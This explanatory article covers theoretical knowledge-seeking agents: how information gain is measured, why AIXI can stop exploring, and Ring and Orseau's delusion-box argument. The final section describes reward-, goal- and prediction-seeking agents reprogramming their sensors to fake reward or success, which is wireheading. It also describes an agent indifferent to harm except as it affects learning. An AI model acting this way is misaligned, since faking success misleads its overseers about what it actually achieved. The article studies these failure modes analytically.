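# Knowledge-seeking agents: machines whose only goal is to gain information

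## How an agent's learning is measured

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical artificial agent whose only goal is to learn about the world it acts in. Most theory of learning machines starts from reward, a number that comes with each observation and whose total the machine learns to maximize. A knowledge-seeking agent uses no reward and takes whichever action it expects to teach it the most. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced the idea in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), as an agent that would need no teacher to set its tasks. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea to worlds that contain chance.

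These agents are mathematical models of rational behavior. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) stress in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that they are not meant to be efficient or practical programs. They are useful because one can prove things about them, but proofs about which agent gains the most information need a unit of information. That unit is the bit, and the method of counting comes from statistics and is older than most of AI.

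### The agent, its world and its hypotheses

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. The environment is whatever produces the observations. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that picks the next action given the history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network, and whose observations are the readings from its cameras and other sensors.

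In the model, the agent and its environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and observations. Leike points out that this suits a program that plays chess. It suits a real robot less well, because the robot's computer is part of the world the robot acts on. Arguments about self-deception and self-modification depend on what happens when the agent and environment are no longer separate.

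The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a set of hypotheses, possibly an infinite one, and each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible next observation, given the history and the action just taken. The theory assumes that the true environment is in the set. This assumption is mild if the set contains every environment that a computer could simulate, but strong if the set is small. The set also limits what the agent can learn. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) gives the example of an unknown number that affects the predictions only through its sign, so that no amount of evidence will teach the agent more about the number than its sign.

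Before any evidence comes in, the agent gives each hypothesis ν (the Greek letter nu) a probability w(ν). These probabilities are its prior. The average of all the hypotheses' predictions, with the prior as weights, is the mixture ξ (xi). It is the agent's own prediction of the next observation o:

ξ(o) = Σ w(ν) · ν(o), where the sum runs over all hypotheses

Here ν(o) is the probability of o according to hypothesis ν. When o arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

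w(ν | o) = w(ν) · ν(o) / ξ(o)

A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. A deterministic hypothesis falls to zero at its first wrong prediction, while a probabilistic one only loses some weight. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next step. Sun and colleagues note that choosing an action doesn't change the agent's beliefs until it receives the resulting observation.

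### Entropy, divergence and information gain

The agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true is the entropy of its beliefs:

H(w) = −Σ w(ν) · log₂ w(ν)

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability. It is 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. The information gain from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The expected information gain of an action is the average gain over all the observations that might follow, weighted by the mixture's probabilities because the mixture is the agent's best forecast.

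A second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Suppose someone designs a code to be as short as possible for messages that follow q, but the messages follow p. The divergence is the average number of extra bits the code uses per message because of this mismatch. It is never negative, it is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes it.

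The statistician Dennis Lindley combined these ideas in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Starting from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, he proposed rating an experiment by the information it provides, given what the experimenter already believes. He meant the measure for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey of the field, the measure had no basis in decision theory until José Bernardo supplied one in 1979. Bernardo treated reporting one's beliefs as the decision, and scored the report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Lindley's measure is then the average improvement in that score. It is still the standard measure, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues,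 2026) treats it as the theoretically optimal objective for a curious machine. However, it is hard to compute, because exact Bayesian inference over a rich set of environments is generally infeasible.

Most of the theory of knowledge-seeking agents relies on an equivalent form of expected information gain. The derivation takes two steps and uses only Bayes' rule.

The posterior, averaged over all possible observations, is the prior again: an agent cannot expect in advance to be swayed in a particular direction. This makes it possible to put the entropy before and the entropy after under one sum, and the expected drop becomes

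Σ over o of ξ(o) · Σ over ν of w(ν | o) · log₂ [ w(ν | o) / w(ν) ]

which is the average divergence of the posterior from the prior. Now Bayes' rule gives two substitutions. The product ξ(o) · w(ν | o) equals w(ν) · ν(o), and the ratio w(ν | o) / w(ν) equals ν(o) / ξ(o). With both in place the expression reads

Σ over ν of w(ν) · Σ over o of ν(o) · log₂ [ ν(o) / ξ(o) ] = Σ over ν of w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

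The expected drop in entropy therefore equals the average divergence of the hypotheses from the mixture, weighted by the agent's belief in each one. Leike states the same identity for whole sequences of actions and calls this weighted average the information-seeking value of a policy.

This form shows that an action is informative only if the hypotheses make different predictions about its outcome. If they all make the same prediction, each coincides with the mixture and every divergence is zero, even when they all predict a coin flip. The sum also equals the entropy of the mixture's prediction minus the average entropy of the hypotheses' own predictions, which is the total unpredictability minus the part due to chance.

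### A worked example

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, A and B, equally likely. It can run a test that comes up heads with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. The agent's mixture of the two hypotheses gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. Under either hypothesis alone, one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

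The definition gives the same number. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether A or B is true. After heads it believes A with probability 0.9, and after tails it believes B with probability 0.9. In both cases 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the agent has gained 0.531 bits.

The figure depends on the prior as much as on the test. If the agent had been 99 percent sure of A beforehand, the same test would have had an expected gain of about 0.025 bits. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) illustrates this with two medical tests whose expected gains vary with how common the condition is.

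Now let the first test come up heads, so that the agent believes A with probability 0.9, and let it run the test again.

| Second result | Probability under the mixture | Belief in A afterwards | Drop in entropy (bits) | Divergence of new beliefs from old (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| Tails | 0.18 | 0.5 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
| Average | | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

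Tails brings the agent back to even odds. Its uncertainty rises by 0.531 bits, so its information gain in this run is negative. The average gain over both results is still positive. It can't be negative, because it equals an average of divergences, which are never negative. *Optimal experimental design* states the general rule that evidence reduces entropy on average, though not for every outcome, and that the average reduction is zero only when the outcome is independent of what one is trying to learn.

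The last two columns of the table agree only in their averages, which matters when rewarding an agent for learning. After heads and then tails, the agent holds the same beliefs it started with, so the drops in entropy add up to zero. The one-step divergences add up to 0.531 + 0.737 = 1.268 bits, more than the single bit there was to learn. Sun and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes. The sum of the one-step divergences rises steadily, while the divergence of the current beliefs from the original prior goes up and down. They conclude that these gains can be added up as a reward only while planning, before the observations are made.

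The guarantee holds only for averages taken under the agent's own mixture, which may be wrong. Suppose B is true but the first heads has misled the agent into being 90 percent sure of A. The second test will then come up tails nine times in ten, and by the entropy measure the agent will lose 0.44 bits on average, because it becomes less confident in a falsehood. Bernardo's reading of the measure handles this case better. The logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the true hypothesis rises on average by KL(B ‖ ξ), here 1.79 bits, and this average rise is never negative, whichever hypothesis is true.

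### Looking more than one step ahead

An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts the results of its actions. An agent that compared actions only by their immediate information gain would never cross a room to reach a laboratory. Sun and colleagues define the value of an action recursively, as the information the agent expects to gain immediately plus the expected value of the situation that follows. This definition works because the expected gains from successive steps add up.

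Suppose the agent in the example can immediately run only a poor test, which gives heads with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. One run gives 0.029 bits of information. The good test is one step away, and walking there gives no information. With a horizon of one step, the agent runs the poor test, but with a horizon of two it walks, because the good test would then give 0.531 bits, while two runs of the poor test would give less than 0.06.

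Planning like this takes a lot of computation. The number of possible futures multiplies at every step by the number of actions times the number of observations, so with ten of each, six steps already give a trillion sequences. With an endless horizon, the total information gain may also be infinite. When the unknown is the exact bias of a coin, for example, the expected information from T tosses grows with the logarithm of T and has no upper limit. The usual remedies are to fix a last step or to discount, which means giving later gains less and less weight. Sun and colleagues show that discounting can still fail if the available experiments keep getting more informative quickly enough. Leike mentions another solution, a prior with finite entropy. The agent then cannot expect to remove more uncertainty than it began with, so an agent with two equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at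 most 1 bit in total.

### Reward, AIXI and the meaning of a sole objective

In reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn by trial and error, each observation arrives with a reward, and a reward-seeking agent maximizes the total reward it expects to collect. The ideal case is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which uses a mixture over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −K. No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly. A knowledge-seeking agent can keep the same hypotheses, Bayes' rule and planning, and Aslanides and colleagues observe that an implementation only has to change the quantity the agent maximizes.

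Reward-seeking agents have a well-known weakness called wireheading, in which an agent gets a high score by tampering with the signal that measures its success. Whether information-seeking agents have the same weakness is a separate question.

Irreversible actions pose a separate danger because they can lead to two kinds of trap. A learning-ending trap is a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it can learn nothing more. A value-destroying trap is the permanent loss of something that others care about, such as the last members of a species, after which the agent can go on learning. Expected information gain counts a learning-ending trap as a loss of future bits, but it counts a value-destroying trap only to the extent that the loss also leaves less to find out.

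Much of the practical work on curious machines uses information gain in a supporting role. In *VIME* (2016), a method for training agents to explore, the gain is a bonus on top of the ordinary reward, and *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) describes artificial curiosity in general as an addition of this kind. The agent then maximizes something like

reward + η · information gain

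where the designer sets the weight η (eta). Suppose such an agent can either pull a lever for a reward of 1 or run the test worth 0.531 bits. With η at 1 it pulls the lever. With η at 2 it runs the test first, and goes to the lever once there is too little left to learn about A and B. Curiosity here is a means of finding reward, and it fades as the agent's uncertainty does.

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, note that the defining feature of internal motivations of this sort is that they can drive an agent's behavior without any outside goal. A knowledge-seeking agent has no other objective, so there is no reward term and no η to set. It will run the test a third time to gain a hundredth of a bit, even if pulling the lever would bring a fortune but no information. It considers benefit or harm to anyone else only when that affects what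 it can still find out.

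## From curiosity signals to the first universal knowledge-seeking agent, 1991 to 2011

Before 2011, researchers mostly used curiosity as a bonus to lead a machine to ordinary reward sooner. The bonus had to be high while the machine was learning and low when it wasn't. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-authored *Planning to Be Surprised*, tried prediction error and then improvement in prediction as the signal around 1991, and information gain in 1995.

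### Error, improvement and information

Schmidhuber's *A Possibility for Implementing Curiosity and Boredom in Model-Building Neural Controllers* (1991) describes a machine in which one neural network, the model, predicts what each action will lead to, and another, the controller, chooses the actions. The controller receives a reward whenever the model predicts badly, so it steers the machine toward situations the model can't yet predict. As the model improves there, the reward falls and the machine moves on, which Schmidhuber called boredom. Many later systems use the same signal as surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual observation. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) lists several.

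Prediction error works well as a curiosity signal in a world without chance, but when events are partly random, a model keeps making errors after it has learned everything there is to learn. Nobody can predict a fair coin, so a machine rewarded for prediction error receives one bit per toss forever and has no reason to leave the coin.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber rewarded a machine for improving its model's predictions. An additional network estimated how reliable these predictions were in each situation, and the machine earned reward when this reliability rose. It would earn nothing for watching coin flips, because practice doesn't make them easier to predict. In a simulated world with unpredictable parts, the system could do better than earlier designs that relied on random search.

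Improvement in prediction is a much better curiosity signal than prediction error, but it depends on the learner as much as on the world. A pattern that the model is too small to learn looks just like noise. A model that forgets something can earn the same reward again by relearning it. Some knowledge also doesn't improve predictions immediately. Reading a map, for example, helps an agent predict the streets far more than it helps predict the map itself.

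Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) used information gain as a reward in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*. Their agent estimated how likely each action was to lead from one state to another, and its reward measured how much each new observation changed these estimates. In some random environments it learned the probabilities much faster than an agent that acted at random. *VASE* (2019), an exploration method, calls the divergence of new beliefs from old ones Bayesian surprise and credits Storck and colleagues with its first use in reinforcement learning. It also objects that the agent registers no surprise until it has updated its beliefs, whereas recordings of brain activity show an instant response. This objection counts against Bayesian surprise as a model of the brain, but it hardly matters for a machine choosing what to explore.

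The table compares the three signals for an ideal learner.

| What the agent observes | Prediction error (surprisal) | Improvement in prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall it knows to be blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin it knows to be fair | 1 bit at every toss | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden card, equally likely to be red or black, at first look | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same card afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

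### Planning for information

Storck and colleagues' agent found informative actions by trial and error. It received its reward after each step and gradually learned which actions had led to reward. This works when the rewards stay the same, but information runs out as the agent collects it, so an action that was very informative last time may provide no information now.

Sun and colleagues (2011) instead had the agent calculate the value of its actions in advance, using their recursive definition. Write g(h, a) for the expected information gain of action a after history h, and V(h) for the most information the agent can expect to gain from then on. Leaving out the discount, the definition reads

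V(h) = max over a of [ g(h, a) + Σ over o of ξ(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o) ]

The calculation accounts for how each observation will change what remains to be learned, so the agent can use it to decide when to leave one source of information for another. Suppose an agent has tossed a coin of unknown bias ten times, having started with every bias equally likely. Another such coin, not yet tossed, lies five steps away. One more toss of the old coin would yield about 0.06 bits and a step toward the new one would yield nothing, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never leaves the old coin. An agent that plans ten steps ahead goes to the new coin, because five steps and five tosses there would yield 0.86 bits, while ten more tosses of the old coin would yield 0.42.

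Sun and colleagues' agent had information as its only objective. In the same year, Orseau designed an agent that also sought only information, but gave it a set of hypotheses as broad as AIXI's and proved a result about its long-run behavior. He was responding to a defect he had found in AIXI.

### How AIXI can stop exploring

In 2010 Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would, on average, end up acting as well as possible in every computable environment. AIXI had seemed to need no curiosity signal because it plans ahead using Bayes' rule, so it experiments whenever it expects the results to bring in more reward than it loses by experimenting.

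*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards of optimality. Both use the shortfall between the reward that the best policy could still collect from the agent's present position and the reward that the agent's own policy will collect. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this shortfall goes to zero in every environment in a given set. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall's average over time goes to zero, which allows the agent to keep making mistakes forever as long as they become rare. Orseau showed that no Bayesian agent whose prior is fixed at the start can meet even the weak standard in all computable environments.

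The key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The proof has a simple structure, which is easiest to follow for an agent that looks one step ahead:

1. Take a world with two actions. A safe action always pays ½, and a probe always pays 0.
2. Suppose the agent went on probing for ever. Every probe that pays 0 refutes the hypotheses that predicted more. The weight of the hypotheses still waiting to be refuted shrinks toward zero, while the true hypothesis keeps its weight, so the payment that the agent expects from the next probe also shrinks toward zero. Once it drops below ½, the safe action is better. The agent must therefore probe for the last time at some step T.
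3. Now build another world that is the same up to step T, but in which the probe pays 1 ever after. A program for this world needs only the old program and the number T, so the world is computable and has a positive weight in AIXI's prior.
4. The agent has the same history in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. In the new world it takes ½ at every step, for ever, when it could have 1.

Orseau's proof extends this to agents that look further ahead, including those with an infinite horizon. Looking ahead makes experiments more attractive, but often not attractive enough. Suppose only two hypotheses are left, the original world and the one with the improved probe, and the program for the improved world is 10 bits longer. AIXI then considers it 1,024 times less likely. If the agent plans m steps ahead, testing the probe once and acting on the result changes the total reward it expects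 by

(m + 1) / (2 × 1,025) − ½

With a horizon of 100 steps this is a loss of 0.45, so the agent doesn't test. It won't test later either, because both hypotheses predict the same reward for the safe action, and taking that action even a million times doesn't change their odds. The test is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than 1,024 steps. AIXI's predictions about the actions it keeps taking converge to the truth, but nothing corrects its predictions about the actions it has given up.

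An unfortunate prior makes this much worse. For any computable rule of behavior, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that rule as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward from doing so. The prior puts most of its weight on worlds that match the ordinary ones until the agent breaks the rule, and then never give reward again. Since the agent never breaks the rule, it never finds out that it would still have received rewards.

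AIXI may not be making a mistake here, since under its prior, running the test lowers its expected reward. Orseau's journal version of the proof, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), calls the behavior suboptimal in a certain sense but "still the most rational one". The fault lies in the problem AIXI has to solve, where learning means giving up reward and some knowledge isn't worth the reward lost.

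Lattimore and Hutter showed that non-Bayesian agents face the difficulty too. They proved that with any computable discounting, no policy that assigns a single action to each history can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Their proof starts from a world where "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. They then construct a world that looks the same to this agent, but where choosing "down" enough times in a row gives a reward of 1 from then on. Always choosing "down" has a value of at least ¾ there, while the agent gets at most ½.

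An agent can meet the weak standard under some kinds of discounting. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that at step t has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random exploration lasting about log t steps. With the usual geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, this agent is weakly optimal, though no computer could run it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* presents a reward-seeking agent that also explores at random and meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including those with chance, provided that its horizon is bounded. So a reward-seeking agent can explore enough, but it needs an extra rule to do so, because maximizing expected reward doesn't produce enough exploration.

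### The agent of 2011

Orseau instead dropped the reward. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* places the new agent halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, a theory in which a passive observer predicts a sequence of data using a mixture of all computable hypotheses. The knowledge-seeking agent uses the same hypotheses and can also act, but like the passive observer it receives no reward.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion work from the same year, give the definition in full. Each hypothesis is a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. It has a prior weight ρ(q), which can be the simplicity weight that AIXI uses. A program is consistent with the history h if it outputs exactly the observations in h when given the actions in h. The agent adds up the prior weights of all the programs that are still consistent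 and calls the total ρ(h). Its utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

The smaller the remaining weight ρ(h), the more the agent has learned. If the set includes every computable world, a small ρ(h) also means that only long programs can still account for what the agent has seen. Ring and Orseau therefore describe the agent as trying to maximize the complexity of what it knows about its world.

To choose an action, the agent considers everything that might happen up to a fixed number of steps ahead. It weights each possible observation by the probability that the surviving programs give it and assumes it will choose the best action at every later step. It counts the utility only at the end, so what it learns along the way has no value of its own. Ring and Orseau say the agent tries to maximize its knowledge "in some distant future".

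For example, suppose there are four hypotheses, each describing a deterministic world, and three tests, X, Y and Z. Each test always gives the same answer in a given world. The agent can also wait, which gives the answer 0 in every world.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Answer to X | Answer to Y | Answer to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
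| D | 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Test X separates A from the rest. Each answer has a probability of ½ and leaves a weight of ½, so the expected remaining weight is 0.5. Test Y gives 0 with probability ¾ and leaves ¾, or gives 1 with probability ¼ and leaves ¼, so the expected remaining weight is 0.625. Test Z eliminates seven eighths of the weight if the answer is 1, but the agent gives that answer a probability of only one eighth. If the agent waits, all of the weight remains.

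| First action | Expected weight left after one step | Expected weight left after two steps, with the best second action |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Y | 0.625 | 0.344 |
| Z | 0.781 | 0.406 |
| Wait | 1.000 | 0.500 |

An agent that looks one step ahead chooses X. An agent that looks two steps ahead starts with Y, although Y eliminates less at first. If Y returns 0, only A and B remain, and X distinguishes them. If Y returns 1, only C and D remain, and Z distinguishes them. Starting with Y therefore always identifies the world in two tests, whereas starting with X sometimes leaves two hypotheses after two tests.

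Orseau also considered a version that scores a history by −log₂ ρ(h) instead of −ρ(h). This agent maximizes the entropy of the observations it expects, so it is called the entropy-seeking agent. The two versions make the same choices in the example above, but they can differ. Suppose one test has two equally likely answers, and another has four answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The version with −ρ(h) prefers the test with two answers, because it leaves an expected weight of 0.50, compared with 0.52 for the other test. The logarithmic version prefers the test with four answers, because its entropy is 1.36 bits, compared with 1 bit for the test with two.

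The logarithmic version is also directly linked to information gain. When every hypothesis is deterministic, the entropy of the next observation equals the expected information gain, because none of that entropy comes from chance. This no longer holds once the world contains real randomness.

### Why exploring no longer competes with anything

Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal at pursuing its own goal for a class of horizon functions, the rules that fix how much each future step counts. Ring and Orseau compare a learning agent with a counterpart that knows the true environment, so it can predict the result of every action. The knowledge-seeking agent's counterpart still scores a history by the weight that survives under the original prior. It is like a teacher who knows how each experiment will turn out and picks the ones that will eliminate the most wrong hypotheses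 for a student. To meet the standard, the learning agent must eventually choose its experiments as well as this counterpart does.

The reason this is possible for knowledge but not for reward is easiest to see with a horizon of one step. Suppose the agent expects a test to eliminate at least half of the remaining weight. Then no single answer can have a probability above 0.71, since otherwise the expected remaining weight would be more than half. Whatever the answer, the test therefore eliminates at least 29 percent of the remaining weight. But the true hypothesis always survives, so the total can never fall below its prior weight. If the true program is 10 bits long, the agent can run at most 20 such tests. The same reasoning works for any threshold, however low, though lower thresholds allow more tests. After a finite time, the agent no longer takes any action from which it expects to learn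 more than the threshold amount.

In the situation where AIXI failed, two hypotheses agree about everything the agent does and differ only about a probe it has stopped using. Their relative weights stay the same until it probes again, so the expected value of the probe stays above some fixed level, while the value of the agent's other actions falls toward zero. Eventually the probe must be the best action left, and a knowledge-seeking agent takes it. With odds of 1,024 to 1, AIXI expected to lose 0.45 in reward by testing the probe. A knowledge-seeking agent expects the test to eliminate about 0.2 percent of the remaining weight, while the safe action would eliminate none.

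When a reward-seeking agent explores, it gives up reward now for the chance of finding more later, and it has to decide how much to give up. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this trade-off, because exploring is how it pursues its goal. In an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau described this as "exploration is exploitation". The agent still has to choose between experiments, as with the two coins, but it judges them all by the information it expects to gain.

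The restriction to certain horizons matters because a badly chosen horizon can make the agent fail even in a simple world. If the horizon is too short, the agent may never reach a distant experiment. Counting utility only at a fixed distance ahead can also make the agent procrastinate. Suppose one test is left and the agent looks two steps ahead. Testing and then waiting leaves the same weight as waiting and then testing. Ring and Orseau break such ties by a fixed ordering of the actions. If waiting comes first, the agent waits, its horizon moves forward one step, and it faces the same tie again.

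A more technical weakness of the logarithmic version is that it needs probabilities that add up to 1. In some universal mixtures they don't, because a program may stop without producing any output. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. One action gets an answer only 10 percent of the time, but the answer reveals which world it is. Another action gets an answer half the time, but the answer is the same in both worlds. The entropy score is 0.43 for the useful action and 0.5 for the useless one, so the agent chooses the useless one. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes the problem.

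### What Orseau expected of such an agent

Orseau's main argument for the agent was that it is autonomous, since it needs no teacher. In the 2014 journal version of *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, he argued that AIXI is an incomplete definition of general intelligence because it depends on a teacher. But the knowledge-seeking agent's autonomy also makes it harder to use, because there is no reward through which to give it a task.

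People usually distinguish between having rational beliefs and pursuing goals rationally. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that the two are the same for an agent whose goal is to know.

Orseau also argued that a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from wireheading. An agent that plants information in its environment already knows what it planted, so it learns nothing new. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he said he wasn't completely sure. Ring and Orseau tested the idea on the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations.

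Orseau warned against equating knowledge-seeking with learning to predict one's future perfectly. The easiest way for an agent to achieve perfect prediction would be to enter a trap where every action leads to the same observation, because its predictions would always be right, though it would learn nothing more. The 2011 agent assigns no value to this, because an observation that every remaining hypothesis predicts eliminates none of them.

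The proof covers only deterministic worlds. Orseau acknowledged that in noisy worlds the agent may mistake noise for information and watch television static forever, and he conceded that this could be called a form of self-delusion. He suspected that even in deterministic worlds the agent had the milder fault of staying with one source of information for too long. He thought the agent he was then finishing with Lattimore and Hutter would occasionally leave such a source to explore the rest of its world before returning.

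## The delusion box, 2011: would a knowledge-seeker deceive itself or others?

An agent can change what reaches its own sensors. A robot can hold a photograph in front of its camera, or rewire the camera so that it always sends the same picture. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would do such things on purpose. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that alters every observation however the agent has programmed it to. They argued that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would all use the box, and that a knowledge-seeking agent would not use it regularly.

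The box stands for any such shortcut that a clever agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. This tampering is a form of wireheading, a term that goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centers of their own brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard considers the box an exact counterpart of the rats' bar for agents that receive reward, and a natural way to extend wireheading to agents that don't. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, in which the agent tampers with the measurement itself instead of exploiting a loophole in the task. A knowledge-seeker has no reward to tamper with, but its score depends on its observations, which the box lets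 it control.

### Four agents and one box

At each step, the agent's action has two parts. One part acts on the world behind the box, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box. The inner environment returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The initial program passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be sufficiently sure of this for their argument to hold. AIXI may not meet this assumption, because Orseau had shown that it can stop exploring too early.

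Ring and Orseau compare four agents that form beliefs and plan in the same way but differ in their utility functions and how they weight time.

| Agent | What gives it a high score | How it weights time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward that comes with each observation, between 0 and 1 | Every step up to a fixed horizon counts equally |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, which can happen only once | Each step of delay halves the score |
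| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Every step up to a fixed horizon counts equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as much of the prior weight as possible | Only what it knows a fixed number of steps ahead counts |

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. The agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, this earns 1 per step, and if it doesn't, the agent earns at least 0, so the plan is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone earns r̄ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so that plan is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore certain to be the better plan when

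P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that otherwise earns no reward, 1/1.5 (about 0.67) for one that averages 0.5, and about 0.91 for one that averages 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well needs to be surer that the box exists before it switches. Ring and Orseau say that the agent will use the box "no later than" this point, because the calculation makes the assumptions least favorable to the box. If the agent instead expects 0.5 per step whether or not the box exists, it will switch once P passes 0.5.

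Statement 2 makes the same claim for the goal-seeking agent. This agent judges success by its observations, so it can program the box to display the shortest sequence that counts as success. If the faked sequence takes k steps and reaching the goal in the world takes n steps, and each step halves the score, then faking is worth at least P · 2^(−k), where P is the probability that the box exists, and real success is worth at most 2^(−n). The agent therefore uses the box when P > 2^(k − n). For a goal that takes ten steps to reach and one step to fake, P only has to be greater than 1 in 512. If faking takes as long as succeeding, the argument doesn't show that the agent would cheat.

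Statement 3 concerns the prediction-seeking agent. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining prior weight, so an agent learning a world of weight ρ makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors. Suppose the worlds containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/8, and the true world, one of them, has a weight of 2^(−40). The agent makes about 3 errors in becoming convinced that there is a box, but up to 40 in learning everything else about the world. Once worlds with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can program the box to repeat one fixed observation and never make another error, but it then loses all contact with the world. Orseau had this problem in mind when he warned against equating knowledge with perfect prediction, though here the agent can create the problem itself.

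The reward-seeking agent loses less than the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because it overwrites only its reward and still receives the rest of its observations. The other two have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau thought these two resemble human drug users more closely than the reward-seeker does, because the reward-seeker keeps both its reasoning and its view of the world.

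"Self-deception" is a loose word for all of this, because none of the agents has to believe anything false. Each one knows what it programmed the box to do. The box breaks the link between the agent's score and the state of the world that its designers wanted the score to track.

### Why the knowledge-seeker has little use for the box

According to Statement 4, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". The argument reverses the one for the prediction-seeker, and the same numbers illustrate it. If the agent always has the box display a fixed pattern, every world that contains a box predicts that pattern, so the agent never rules out any of these worlds. The remaining weight can't fall below 1/8, and the agent learns at most 3 bits. If the agent looks at the inner environment instead, the weight can fall toward 2^(−40), which corresponds to 40 bits. The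 agent scores higher when less weight remains, so it chooses to look at the inner environment.

In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau said that, unlike reward, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". A reward of 1 raises a reward-seeking agent's score even if the agent arranged it, but a knowledge-seeking agent gains no information from an observation it arranged.

The agent may still use the box occasionally. Suppose half of the remaining weight belongs to worlds with a working box. Programming the box to show a pattern that would not otherwise appear is then a good experiment, because either result rules out half of the weight. Running the same program again teaches the agent nothing.

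A knowledge-seeker also has no reason to avoid a program that merely recodes its observations. If the box turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, the agent can reverse the change in its calculations and loses no information. If the box shows only ten pixels out of a hundred, the agent usually does lose information. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) cites the data processing inequality, a general rule that altering a signal can never make it more informative about its source. The box therefore can't leave a knowledge-seeker better off than it was without it.

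### How far the argument reaches

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard also notes that their arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

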